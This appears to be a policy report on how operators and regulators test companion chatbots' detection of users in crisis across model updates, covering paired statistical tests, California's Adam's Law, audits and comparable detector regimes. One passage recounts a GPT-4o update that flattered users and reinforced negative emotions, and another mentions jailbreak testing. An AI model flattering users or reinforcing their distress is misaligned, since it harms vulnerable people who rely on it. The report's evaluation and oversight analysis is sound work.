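OpenAI released the model anyway and reported that experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It had given the same reassurance in March and May. This is weak evidence because, as OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), undesired replies are so rare and the experiments so small that the estimates have wide error bars. Suppose that 100,000 people use each version for a week and 0.15 percent of each group, or 150 people, are in crisis. If the old version fails 5 percent of those people and the new one fails 10 percent, the operator would expect about 7 and 15 failures, respectively, and would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three.

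A regression can also affect only one kind of input. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored about the same as its predecessor on written messages showing an intention to self-harm (95.8 percent, compared with 95.9), but its self-harm score on prompts that combined text with images fell from 97.6 to 93.6 percent.

Some regressions may be a side effect of making a chatbot less cautious. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant to refuse less and to drop what OpenAI called "overly defensive or moralizing preambles". According to the model's system card, it performed worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant, though the card does not attribute the decline to that design. The trade-off is not inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

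Scores for the same model also differ from card to card. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4 percent in May and 81.6 percent in August, a larger gap than the regression in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because it changes its test sets, graders and policies over time and rescores the latest versions of older models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the score on messages showing an intention to self-harm from 87.4 to 93.3 percent, but in its November card it reported 89.3 percent for both versions. An operator therefore has to run the old and new versions again on the same cases and with the same graders, rather than compare the new score with an old one from its files.

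These scores show that safety behaviour can improve or worsen by several percentage points between versions, so a newer model is not always safer. Like OpenAI's earlier compliance figures, they are not detection rates.

### What Adam's Law requires before an update

California has made some retesting a legal duty. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Under the final text, from 1 July 2027, operators that allow users under 18 must document a risk assessment before they make a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

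The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm", a term that includes reasonably foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm to a child. It must cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted, and describe any other evaluations. An operator that relied solely on public benchmarks must justify that choice, which is sensible because developers may have trained their models on published cases. The operator must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and document them.

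The law sets no pass mark and does not expressly require a comparison with the previous version. It also doesn't list a missed crisis as a covered harm in itself, so an operator could write an assessment that never states how sensitive the chatbot's crisis detection is. But one provision encourages a comparison. It requires an independent audit before release if the assessment shows an increased risk to children, which can't be determined without knowing the previous risk.

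A "substantial modification" is a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The condition about material change could be read as applying only to "other update", in which case every new version would count, however small. But the word "other" suggests that all three are kinds of update and that the condition applies to each.

A new language model is the clearest case for retesting. It is a new version in any ordinary sense, and the system cards show that performance can change considerably. An operator might still argue that the change made no material difference, but it would need its own test results to support that.

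A prompt edit is harder to classify. An operator might add the sentence "Keep replies short and cheerful". The chatbot still has the same features, but it may now leave out the hotline number. Whether the edit is a substantial modification depends on its effect, which the operator cannot judge from the edit's length. The operator has to test the chatbot first to find out whether the law requires an assessment.

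An operator must assess a material change even if it improves safety, because the definition covers changes in either direction. Lowering a classifier's threshold, for example, helps the system detect more users in crisis, but a lower threshold that prevented 45 misses a week and added 19,970 false positives, as in the earlier comparison of two systems, would be material. The law has no exception for urgent fixes, so an operator that discovers a dangerous weakness must assess the repair before releasing it. It can save time by assessing a range of thresholds in advance, since one assessment may cover a set of comparable chatbots.

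The duty to assess a chatbot depends on changes to the product, not on a fixed schedule. Earlier versions of the bill required an assessment every year, according to CalMatters' successive summaries. Under the final text, an operator that does not change its chatbot does not have to repeat the assessment, even if users begin to express themselves differently. A chatbot already available on 1 July 2027 seems to need no assessment until its first substantial modification.

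The law requires memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, to be off by default for children. For users aged 16 and 17, it may be on by default only with effective guardrails against "degradation of the operator’s child safety measures". Information needed for the child's safety does not count as memory, so an operator can still keep track of earlier crises and referrals.

### A paired comparison

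Suppose an operator runs the old and new versions of its chatbot on the same 1,000 crisis cases. The old version detects 950 of them. The new version misses 30 cases that the old one detected, and detects 12 that the old one missed.

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version misses | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

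Sensitivity has fallen by 1.8 percentage points, from 95.0 to 93.2 percent. To find out whether this could be chance, the tester can ignore the 958 cases on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally good, the other 42 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b for the newly missed cases and c for the newly caught ones, the statistic is

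(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 5 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.005). The exact form of the test, which OpenAI uses to compare models in its May card, gives p ≈ 0.008.

Testing both versions on the same cases makes the test much more powerful. If the tester had given each version a different set of 1,000 cases and obtained the same two sensitivities, p would be about 0.09, and many people would dismiss the decline as chance.

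Some of the 42 changes would probably occur without any update, because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run. Running the old version twice shows how many. This noise does not favour either version, but it makes a real difference harder to see. Running every case several times reduces the noise. The tester also needs a second paired comparison on harmless conversations, since an update can double the false positives without changing sensitivity.

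### Proving that the new version is not worse

An operator might release an update unless a test shows a significant decline. This rule gives operators an incentive to run small tests, which are less likely to detect a real decline. If, in a test of 100 cases, the updated model misses 3 that the old one caught and catches 1 that the old one missed, sensitivity falls by 2 points. The update still passes because p is about 0.6, though the data are compatible with a true decline of about 5 points.

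A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The operator decides in advance how large a decline it could tolerate, called the margin, and releases the update only if the data rule out a decline that large. With n cases, the upper 95 percent limit on the decline is approximately

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the 1,000 cases, this is 1.8 + 1.1 = 2.9 points. The update fails with a margin of 2 points but passes with a margin of 3 points, even though McNemar's test shows that it is worse than the old version.

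Choosing the margin therefore means judging how many more missed users are acceptable, and the operator should state it as that number. In the earlier example with 1,500 users in crisis each week, a margin of 3 points allows up to 45 more missed users a week, and a margin of 1 point allows up to 15. A smaller margin requires a larger test. If the two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 4.2 percent of cases, as in the example, an operator needs about 650 cases for an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 2,600 with a margin of 1 point.

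If an operator compares each version only with the one before it, small declines can add up unnoticed. On fixed self-harm conversations, the May card reports safe replies at 93.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant, 88.4 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87.8 percent for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls the last two results comparable, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the share of unsafe replies nearly doubled, from 6.4 to 12.2 percent. An operator can prevent this by also testing each new version against a fixed reference version and keeping the same limit on total decline from it after every update.

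### How a test set wears out

A test set loses value each time an operator uses it to make a decision. Suppose a new version is worse than the old one by exactly the allowed margin and has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developers adjust it slightly and try again, up to 20 times in total, the chance that at least one attempt passes is as high as 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real figure would be lower because all the attempts use the same cases, but it would still be well above 5 percent.

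If developers study the 30 newly missed cases and train the model until it detects them, the score recovers, but the model may still miss users who express themselves in slightly different words. Once every version scores close to 100 percent, the test set can no longer show improvement. OpenAI gave this as its reason for replacing its older safety tests with harder ones.

The harder tests are biased against older models, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model's replies vary, so it would do better on some of those cases on a second attempt, even without an update. This may explain a small part of the rise from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on the mental-health test that OpenAI introduced with its October 2025 update.

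An operator can keep a test set useful for longer by withholding it from the developers, using it only for the final release decision, and replacing some of the cases after each use. The developers can practise on a separate set. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in training.

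Test software can also fail. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test, OpenAI corrected them because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one can help catch such errors, because an unexpected change in the old model's score points to a fault in the test.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent updates impractical. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

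Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing and testing each change, including the data, performance measures and acceptance criteria. In the third, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to make a change that fails its test or that the plan does not cover.

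Most companion chatbots are not medical devices, so these plans do not apply to them, but an operator could write one voluntarily. The plan might let the operator move the classifier's threshold within a stated range and add new slang to the training data. For each change, the operator would commit to a paired test on 1,000 unseen crisis cases with a margin of 2 points, a similar test on harmless conversations, and separate results for teenagers. A new language model would fall outside the plan and need a full assessment. The operator could also use the plan to answer Colorado's draft question about how operators check reliability after changes.

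The main difference from Adam's Law is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's tests and criteria before any change takes place. Under Adam's Law, the operator chooses its own tests and decides whether an update is material. It can make those decisions after seeing the results, so it can easily call a disappointing score immaterial. A dated, written plan would at least show that the operator had set its criteria first. The approach works less well for companies whose suppliers replace the underlying model every few weeks, because nobody can specify what a model that doesn't exist yet will change.

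### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Operators can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a small group first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and that ChatGPT's paying users were due to get it within days.

A short first stage detects only gross failures, such as empty replies or notifications that never load. If 1 percent of a million users receive the update, about 15 of them will be in crisis in a given week. If sensitivity fell from 95 to 50 percent, the system would miss about seven more people, and weekly flags would drop from about 114 to 107, well within normal variation.

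A better way to test a classifier is to run the new version silently on live messages while the old one continues to trigger referrals. Clinicians then review only the cases where the two disagree. This lets them measure b and c on real users without exposing anyone to the untested version. The method does not reveal crises that both versions miss, but these do not affect the difference between them. It works less well for a new chatbot model, because the user's next message depends on which reply they saw.

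After full release, the operator has to keep sampling unflagged conversations because changes in how users write can lower sensitivity. Adam's Law adds two sources of information. Operators must give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents. They must also preserve the relevant records for at least three years if they have notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat, or know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The law lets operators use children's information to protect user safety, so these records could arguably supply test cases for the next version.

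If monitoring reveals a problem, the operator must be able to restore the old version. It should save the model, prompt, classifier, threshold and memory settings together, because restoring only one of them creates a combination that nobody has tested. An operator that rents its model also depends on the supplier to keep the old version available.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and reinforce negative emotions. It changed the system prompt two days later as a stopgap and began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day. By OpenAI's own account, its tests before release had looked good and users in a trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement with users and went ahead.

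## How other legally required detectors are tested

Governments already require detectors for other dangers, such as drowsy drivers, explosives in luggage and illegal images online. For each, someone has had to decide who runs the test, which cases it uses and how many errors are acceptable. Those decisions show what a workable test of crisis detection could look like.

### Driver drowsiness warnings in the European Union

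Fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25 percent of road crashes in the EU, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021). EU law requires cars, vans, lorries and buses built to go faster than 70 km/h to have a system that warns a drowsy driver, and this regulation sets out the test for that system.

A drowsiness warning system infers drowsiness from the driving, for example from fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones. No programmable machine can fully reproduce a tired driver, so the manufacturer has to test the system with people, on the road or in a simulator. Once participants start to feel sleepy, they rate themselves about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The system must warn them by the time they reach level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

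Under the regulation, a warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it is at least 7. If the rating rises to 8 or 9 and no warning comes, the case is a miss unless the test continues and the next rating is 7 or below. If the next rating is 7, the manufacturer records the case as an outlier. If it is below 7, the manufacturer excludes the data because the driver's ratings are probably unreliable.

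The test needs at least ten drivers who had no part in developing the system, each contributing at least one correct warning or one miss. The manufacturer calculates the system's sensitivity for each driver and averages the results. The system passes if the average is above 40 percent or if the lower end of the 90 percent confidence interval is above 20 percent. On an open road, the thresholds are 35 and 17.5 percent.

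These requirements are weak. A system tested in a simulator on ten drivers, with one drowsy episode each, passes if it detects five of the episodes. A system with a true sensitivity of 30 percent would pass about 15 percent of the time. Five detections in ten episodes show only that sensitivity is above about 22 percent, by the exact method described earlier.

The Commission set the pass mark at a level it considered "realistic and attainable", because the technology was immature and drowsiness affects people differently. Regulators of crisis detection could follow this precedent and set a pass mark before a highly accurate method exists, although the public may assume that an approved system works better than it does.

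The pass mark does not limit false alarms. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors in real driving, but a system that beeped every few minutes would still meet the sensitivity requirement. Similarly, a chatbot could refer every user by printing a hotline number under every reply. Drivers may mute the warnings, but the warnings resume the next time the vehicle is started.

A technical service, an organisation that carries out tests for the approval authority, checks the manufacturer's report. It can ask for raw data, including data the manufacturer excluded. It also runs a test the manufacturer designed, and may repeat it up to twice if the system gives no warning. A system that gives a warning half the time would have an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three attempts, though the service must analyse the cause of every failed run.

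Roadworthiness inspections after approval can confirm that a drowsiness detector is switched on and its software is intact. The regulation does not require anyone to measure the detector's sensitivity again among ordinary drivers, so approval does not show how many drowsy drivers it misses in use.

Optalert argues in *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* that a test based on the Karolinska scale measures the wrong thing. Optalert has a commercial interest in how carmakers test for drowsiness, but the objection is reasonable, since a sleepy person may be a poor judge of their own state. The regulation also accepts other measures, including video ratings by at least three sleep experts working independently.

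### Airport explosives detection in the United States

Under section 44913 of the federal transportation code, in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must certify explosives detectors before anyone can be required to deploy them. It must certify that the equipment can detect, "under realistic air carrier operating conditions", the amounts and types of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft. The TSA bases its decision on tests that follow protocols it developed with outside scientists.

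The original version, which Congress passed in 1990, required airlines to install equipment only once the government had certified that it worked. Until certified equipment is on the market, the TSA can deploy other devices that significantly improve security, but it must have them replaced later. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required officials to ensure that airports had enough detection systems to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002 (Section 44901, GPO 2011).

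The state chatbot laws have no certification step, so operators must detect or respond to crisis expressions even if no public body has shown that any method works.

The statute sets no detection rate and no limit on false alarms. The government keeps the detailed detection standards secret, because a smuggler could use them to choose an amount that the machines would miss. Congress did fund research in 2001 into more accurate baggage scanners, to reduce the number of false positives "requiring additional security measures".

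Certified equipment can still be part of a screening process that fails. In 2015, news organizations reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The law requires checkpoint equipment to detect the weapons and explosives that terrorists would probably use, under realistic operating conditions (Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 44925*). But the tests measured the whole checkpoint, including the officers who read the images and search passengers. The testers were also trying to beat the system, so their 96 percent success rate is not an estimate of how often checkpoints miss a typical threat.

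A regulator could test companion chatbots in a similar way, by opening ordinary accounts and having testers write as users in crisis. This would check every step from the tester's message to the referral, in the app the public uses, without anyone reading real users' messages. The results would depend on how closely the testers' messages resembled real ones, and the operator would have to make sure no test triggered a call to the emergency services.

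### Age estimation in Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's August draft sets an accuracy requirement for estimating users' ages, but not for detecting crises. Under Rule 9.2, an operator's method must be "reasonably effective at identifying users under age 18" and perform consistently, and tests must show accuracy "in line with industry standard rates" (Colorado Department of Law). One generally accepted option is a method that satisfies ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age-assurance systems. An operator cannot rely on an inconclusive result to conclude that a user is an adult.

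Operators must also report how many users they mistook for adults and how many they mistook for minors. These figures include only the errors that operators discover.

The same draft has no such accuracy requirement for crisis detection. Operators must report what share of their referrals were warranted, but they do not have to match an industry rate or count missed crises.

A rule that refers to industry rates works only if someone measures the industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this for age estimation. Developers volunteer their software, and NIST runs it on government photographs that the developers cannot see. Its May 2024 report covered six products and about 11.5 million photographs. On visa photographs, the best product was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in 2014. Accuracy varied with image quality and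 with the person's sex, age and region of birth. NIST publishes the results but sets no pass mark.

An average error in years does not show how many children a system would let through. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.1 years means a standard deviation of about 3.9. Software with an age limit of 18 would then accept someone who had just turned 17 about 40 percent of the time. Raising the limit to 25 would cut this to 2 percent, but the software would also reject about 78 percent of 22-year-olds, who would have to prove their age in another way. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the software accepts children and how often it rejects adults at the limit in use, just as it needs a crisis classifier's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use.

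Public benchmarks for crisis detection, such as DistressBench, mostly compare language models, so an operator could not use them to show that its finished app matches an industry rate.

### Content detection in the United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to order an online service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. Accredited technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government publishes on Ofcom's advice.

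The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contain pass marks for the quality of a developer's evidence, not for the technology's error rates. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The technology then needs

- 80 out of 100 for performance metrics
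- 40 out of 100 for each of the 15 other objectives, such as the quality of the test data
- 60 out of 100 for each of four groups of objectives: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability
- 60 out of 100 overall.

The overall requirement is redundant. The overall score is a weighted average of the four group scores, so it cannot be below 60 if each of them is at least 60.

With this method, a mediocre detector that is well documented could outscore a better one that isn't. The results must show that the technology can detect the content and suits its intended setting, but the draft sets no maximum error rate, so the assessor has to judge what is good enough.

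In Ofcom's illustrative audit questions, the only metric the developer must report is the false positive rate. It may also report others, including the miss rate. The drowsiness test, by contrast, counts misses and ignores false alarms. Requiring the false positive rate makes sense because Ofcom expects the software to scan mostly innocent material, where even a low rate produces many wrong flags.

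The scoring could still let a developer pass with a serious gap in its answers. The first of the five illustrative questions on performance metrics asks for the overall results, including the false positive rate. A developer that scored 0 on this question and 5 on the other four would have 20 points out of 25, which is exactly 80 percent. Ofcom may change the questions, and it could prevent this by making the first one compulsory.

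Ofcom originally proposed a second stage of independent performance testing, in which an assessor would run each technology on the same data. In December 2024, Ofcom discussed how to reduce the risk that developers had already used that data. By May 2026, it had rejected mandatory independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

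Independent tests would have raised the cost. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that an audit-only scheme would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million to set up, and one with independent tests £1.2 million to £9.3 million. Part of the difference is the cost of obtaining illegal images lawfully and storing them securely. Conversations about suicide are sensitive, but a tester can write or simulate them without handling illegal material, so independent tests of chatbots should be cheaper.

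*Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) also criticises Ofcom's separate proposals for some larger platforms to assess and adopt detection technology. It observes that the proposals describe an evaluation process without setting concrete parameters, and notes that human rights law requires such obligations to be clear and certain. The audit scores are more definite than these proposals, but they don't set an acceptable error rate either.

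There is no evidence yet of how accredited technology performs in use. In February 2026 the system was not operational and Ofcom had issued no orders, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026). The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. PUBLIC estimated that the scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up and each accreditation 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom started in September 2026, the first technology would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028 on these estimates.

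### Pass marks compared

The table adds Colorado's draft rules on crisis detection for comparison. The British entry describes Ofcom's May draft.

| Detector | Who provides or checks the evidence | Pass mark | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warnings, EU | Manufacturer tests, technical service checks | Average sensitivity above 40%, or lower confidence limit above 20% | None |
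| Airport explosives, US | TSA certifies from test results | None in the statute; detailed standards are secret | None in the statute |
| Age estimation, Colorado draft | Operator must have quantified test results | Accuracy in line with industry rates | None stated |
| Illegal content, UK draft | Developer submits evidence, Ofcom or its appointee grades it | 80 out of 100 for evidence on performance | None, but the developer must report the rate |
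| Crisis detection, Colorado draft | Operator reports, the Department may verify | None | None, but the operator must report the share of warranted referrals |

Only the drowsiness regulation has a public numerical minimum for sensitivity, and none of the five has a public numerical limit on false alarms. A state that set both for crisis detection would go further than any of these regulators.

### What a crisis test could borrow

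The drowsiness regulation's written protocol is the most useful part to copy. A crisis protocol could count a case as a miss if the user sees no referral within two replies of the first crisis expression. It could also let testers exclude a conversation only if clinicians cannot agree on its label, and require them to report every exclusion. Similarly, the drowsiness regulation bars manufacturers from excluding drivers because the system missed them. Without such rules, an operator could look at the results and then discard its failures as unclear cases.

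NIST's method of keeping the test material away from developers would also work for chatbots. A testing body could hold the test conversations, run them through the operator's app and return only the totals for each group of users. Developers could not train on the missed cases, but they would learn little about what to fix. The body could release old cases whenever it replaced them with new ones.

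A numerical floor on sensitivity would need a much larger sample than the ten drivers in the EU test, because even ten detections in ten cases would show only that sensitivity is above 74 percent. A limit on false alarms could be an upper confidence limit on the share of harmless conversations that trigger a referral.

A single floor might not suit every kind of crisis expression, because chatbots handle open statements much better than indirect signs. A regulator that wanted an attainable standard, as the Commission did, could set a high floor for open statements and a lower one for indirect signs, and raise the lower one as systems improve.

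Regulators have less reason to keep chatbot standards secret than airport standards. Smugglers look for amounts just below a detector's limit, but most people in crisis are not trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. A regulator could therefore publish the pass mark and each operator's error rates, and keep only the test conversations private.

### Where the comparison fails

For the other detectors, testers can usually establish the correct result. They know whether they put an explosive in a bag, and they can check an age estimated from a photograph against the person's date of birth. To decide whether a chatbot user's message expresses a crisis, testers can rely only on clinicians' judgement of what the user meant, and clinicians often disagree.

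Drowsiness detection is the closest comparison, because testing it also depends on people's ratings. The EU regulation makes these ratings more consistent by fixing the wording of the scale and training all participants in the same way. Sleep experts who rate videos must first rate a training video and score at least 0.70 on a measure of agreement with the correct ratings. A crisis test could likewise require clinicians to rate a set of reference conversations before they label any cases. Someone would still have to decide the correct ratings for those conversations, and experts could reasonably dispute them.

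All EU countries use the same sleepiness threshold to test driver drowsiness detectors, but state chatbot laws differ on what counts as a crisis expression. A test shared across states would therefore need separate labels for each definition.

Chatbots also change much faster than cars or scanners. The British feasibility study discusses accrediting one version of a product for four years, with a new assessment after a significant update. Although this technology changes more slowly than chatbots, the software company Cyacomb still asked Ofcom which changes would take a product outside its accreditation. Ofcom's illustrative questions give full marks for studies of performance over an extended period, preferably more than a year. A chatbot's underlying model could be out of date long before such a study ended.

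A workable crisis test would have to be quick and cheap enough to repeat after every material update. Simulated conversations scored by automated graders, as in VERA-MH, come close. A regulator could approve the tests and limits for small changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

Accreditation would not show how well a component works in a particular product. Ofcom assesses technology before it knows which service will use it, and says it will consider a separate compatibility test when it plans to order a particular service to use the technology. An operator that bought an accredited crisis classifier would still have to test it in its own app.

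## Who audits and certifies the result

Someone has to run a crisis test on the operator's finished app and vouch for the result. It could be the operator, an auditor the operator pays, an organisation the state has designated, a regulator with its own testers, or a court after a user has come to harm.

### Five possible certifiers

The operator knows its system best. It can test every version, even one that stays online for only a week, and review real conversations without sharing them with another company. But it benefits from a good result, and it chooses the test cases, the graders and what to publish. It could report an accurate score that covers only cases where users openly say they are in crisis, which its chatbot handles well.

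A paid auditor has more distance and can compare the operator with others, but it also wants the operator to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this conflict of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much the payment alone mattered.

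Operators can also try several auditors until one passes their system. If a bad system has a 20 percent chance of passing with any one auditor, it has a 59 percent chance of passing with at least one of four (1 − 0.8⁴).

When the state designates auditing organisations, it checks their competence and conflicts of interest in advance, which most buyers and users cannot do. But if operators still choose and pay the organisation that audits them, the commercial pressure remains, and the state's approval may make a weak test look stronger than it is.

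A regulator that runs its own tests does not depend on operators for business, and it can give all of them the same cases. The testing need not cost much. If three clinicians each reviewed 300 conversations, at ten minutes per conversation, the work would take 150 hours per app. But an agency needs staff who can design and run such tests. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an early version of the state's auditor programme, in which the agency would not have done any testing itself, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025).

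A court can force an operator to hand over internal records and can make its staff testify under oath. But it acts only after harm has occurred, and a verdict in one case does not show how often the system fails.

### The audits that SB 243 lost

California first proposed independent audits for companion chatbots in 2025. As of July, SB 243 required regular third-party audits and a public summary of the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). TechNet and other trade groups objected that audits and annual reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The committee accepted that audits might be costly but argued that they keep companies from "grading their own homework".

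Amendments of 4 September replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the amendments as a whole lost the bill some support, according to a floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, withdrew its support three days later. In the group's letter, *SB 243*, Haworth (2025) named the loss of audits as one of four changes that undermined the bill and warned of "a false sense of protection".

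Neither that floor analysis nor the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) gives a reason for the change. Cost is one likely explanation. The trade groups' complaint about audits appears in the July analysis but not in the September ones, although TechNet still opposed the bill on other grounds. Politics may also have contributed. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that the governor's office consulted on the last amendments, and that some industry groups came to prefer SB 243 to the stricter AB 1064. In TechCrunch's *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots is close to becoming law*, Senator Becker, a co-author, defended the amended bill as avoiding "a lot of paperwork for nothing", but he was speaking of the whole bill.

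The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that earlier versions of SB 243, AB 1064 and two other AI bills contained audit requirements, but that California had not yet enacted any. The analysis quotes trade groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. That inference rests on a letter about a different bill, so it is weak evidence of why SB 243 lost its audit requirement.

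### Audits under Adam's Law

In September 2026, Adam's Law brought audits back for chatbots that children use. The final version of the law is weaker than the draft the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April.

| | April draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | By 1 January 2029, or before a later launch, then every two years |
| Rules for auditors | Written by the Attorney General | Left to a separate law, AB 1405 |
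| Who receives the full report | The Attorney General, every time | The Attorney General, on request and for cause |
| Access for researchers | Yes, under confidentiality agreements | None |
| Public information | Annual state report with compliance rates and deficiencies | Operator's high-level summary |

The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, contains two versions of the audit section. One requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if AB 1405 does not take effect by 1 January 2027. The governor has signed AB 1405, and it should take effect on that date, so the other version should apply. That version has no perjury clause, although the official digest at the top of the law still mentions one.

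Under the version that should apply, the auditor's report must cover:

- the operator's policies for meeting each requirement of the law
- the measures it took against risks to children, with documentation of how it tested whether they work
- its internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them
- any material deviation from the law, with an explanation.

The operator sends the Attorney General a summary of the report within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary online within 90 days. The operator itself writes the Attorney General's summary, and a company officer attests to its accuracy, but not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General needs cause to obtain the full report and must keep it confidential, though the state can use it in enforcement. Cause would probably have to come from the operator's own summary, news reports, or the complaints system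 that the Attorney General must set up by 2028.

These duties leave large gaps. The audit covers only the chapter on children, so nobody has to audit crisis detection for adults. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, a group that probably includes many companies whose only product is a companion app. Audits are also two years apart. In that time, an operator that adopted new models at the pace OpenAI released them in autumn 2026, four in eleven weeks, would go through about 38 versions. The operator needs an audit before release only if it makes a substantial modification that its own assessment links to an increased risk.

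### How a poor detector could pass

The law defines a child safety audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" necessary for compliance. An auditor could argue that a crisis classifier is such a system, and that assessing it means measuring how many crises it misses. An operator could reply that the law mostly requires the report to describe policies and controls. The auditor must include documentation of the operator's tests, but the law does not require the auditor to repeat them, and it does not set a score the operator must reach.

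Suppose an operator has a written crisis protocol and a senior manager responsible for it. Before release, the operator's staff tested the classifier on 200 explicit statements of suicidal intent, and the classifier detected 196. The auditor interviews the manager, reads the test results, and traces 500 flags through the logs, finding that each led to a referral. Every control works as documented, so the auditor can truthfully report no deviation.

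Among the app's teenage users in crisis, however, 40 percent express it only indirectly, and the classifier detects half of them. Its sensitivity is

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.79

The system misses about 318 out of 1,500 such users. The auditor could not have found them by tracing flags to referrals, because the system never flagged them.

A performance audit would reveal the problem. The auditor would run 300 new crisis conversations through the app, including 120 that express the crisis indirectly. The auditor would expect the app to detect about 236 of the 300, a sensitivity of 79 percent (95 percent interval, about 74 to 83 percent). The auditor would also run harmless conversations to measure false positives, and would need a sample of real conversations, including unflagged ones, to choose a realistic share of indirect cases.

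A performance audit does not show whether staff respond to repeated alerts at night, whether the operator fixes failures it knows about, or whether users get the same version the auditor tested. A process audit can check all three, so an auditor should do both.

The draft of California's SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026 provided for minimum standards for both an AI system's "operational effectiveness" and its internal controls, but the enacted law defines an audit only in terms of "internal controls, processes, or systems".

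### Designated organisations and registered auditors

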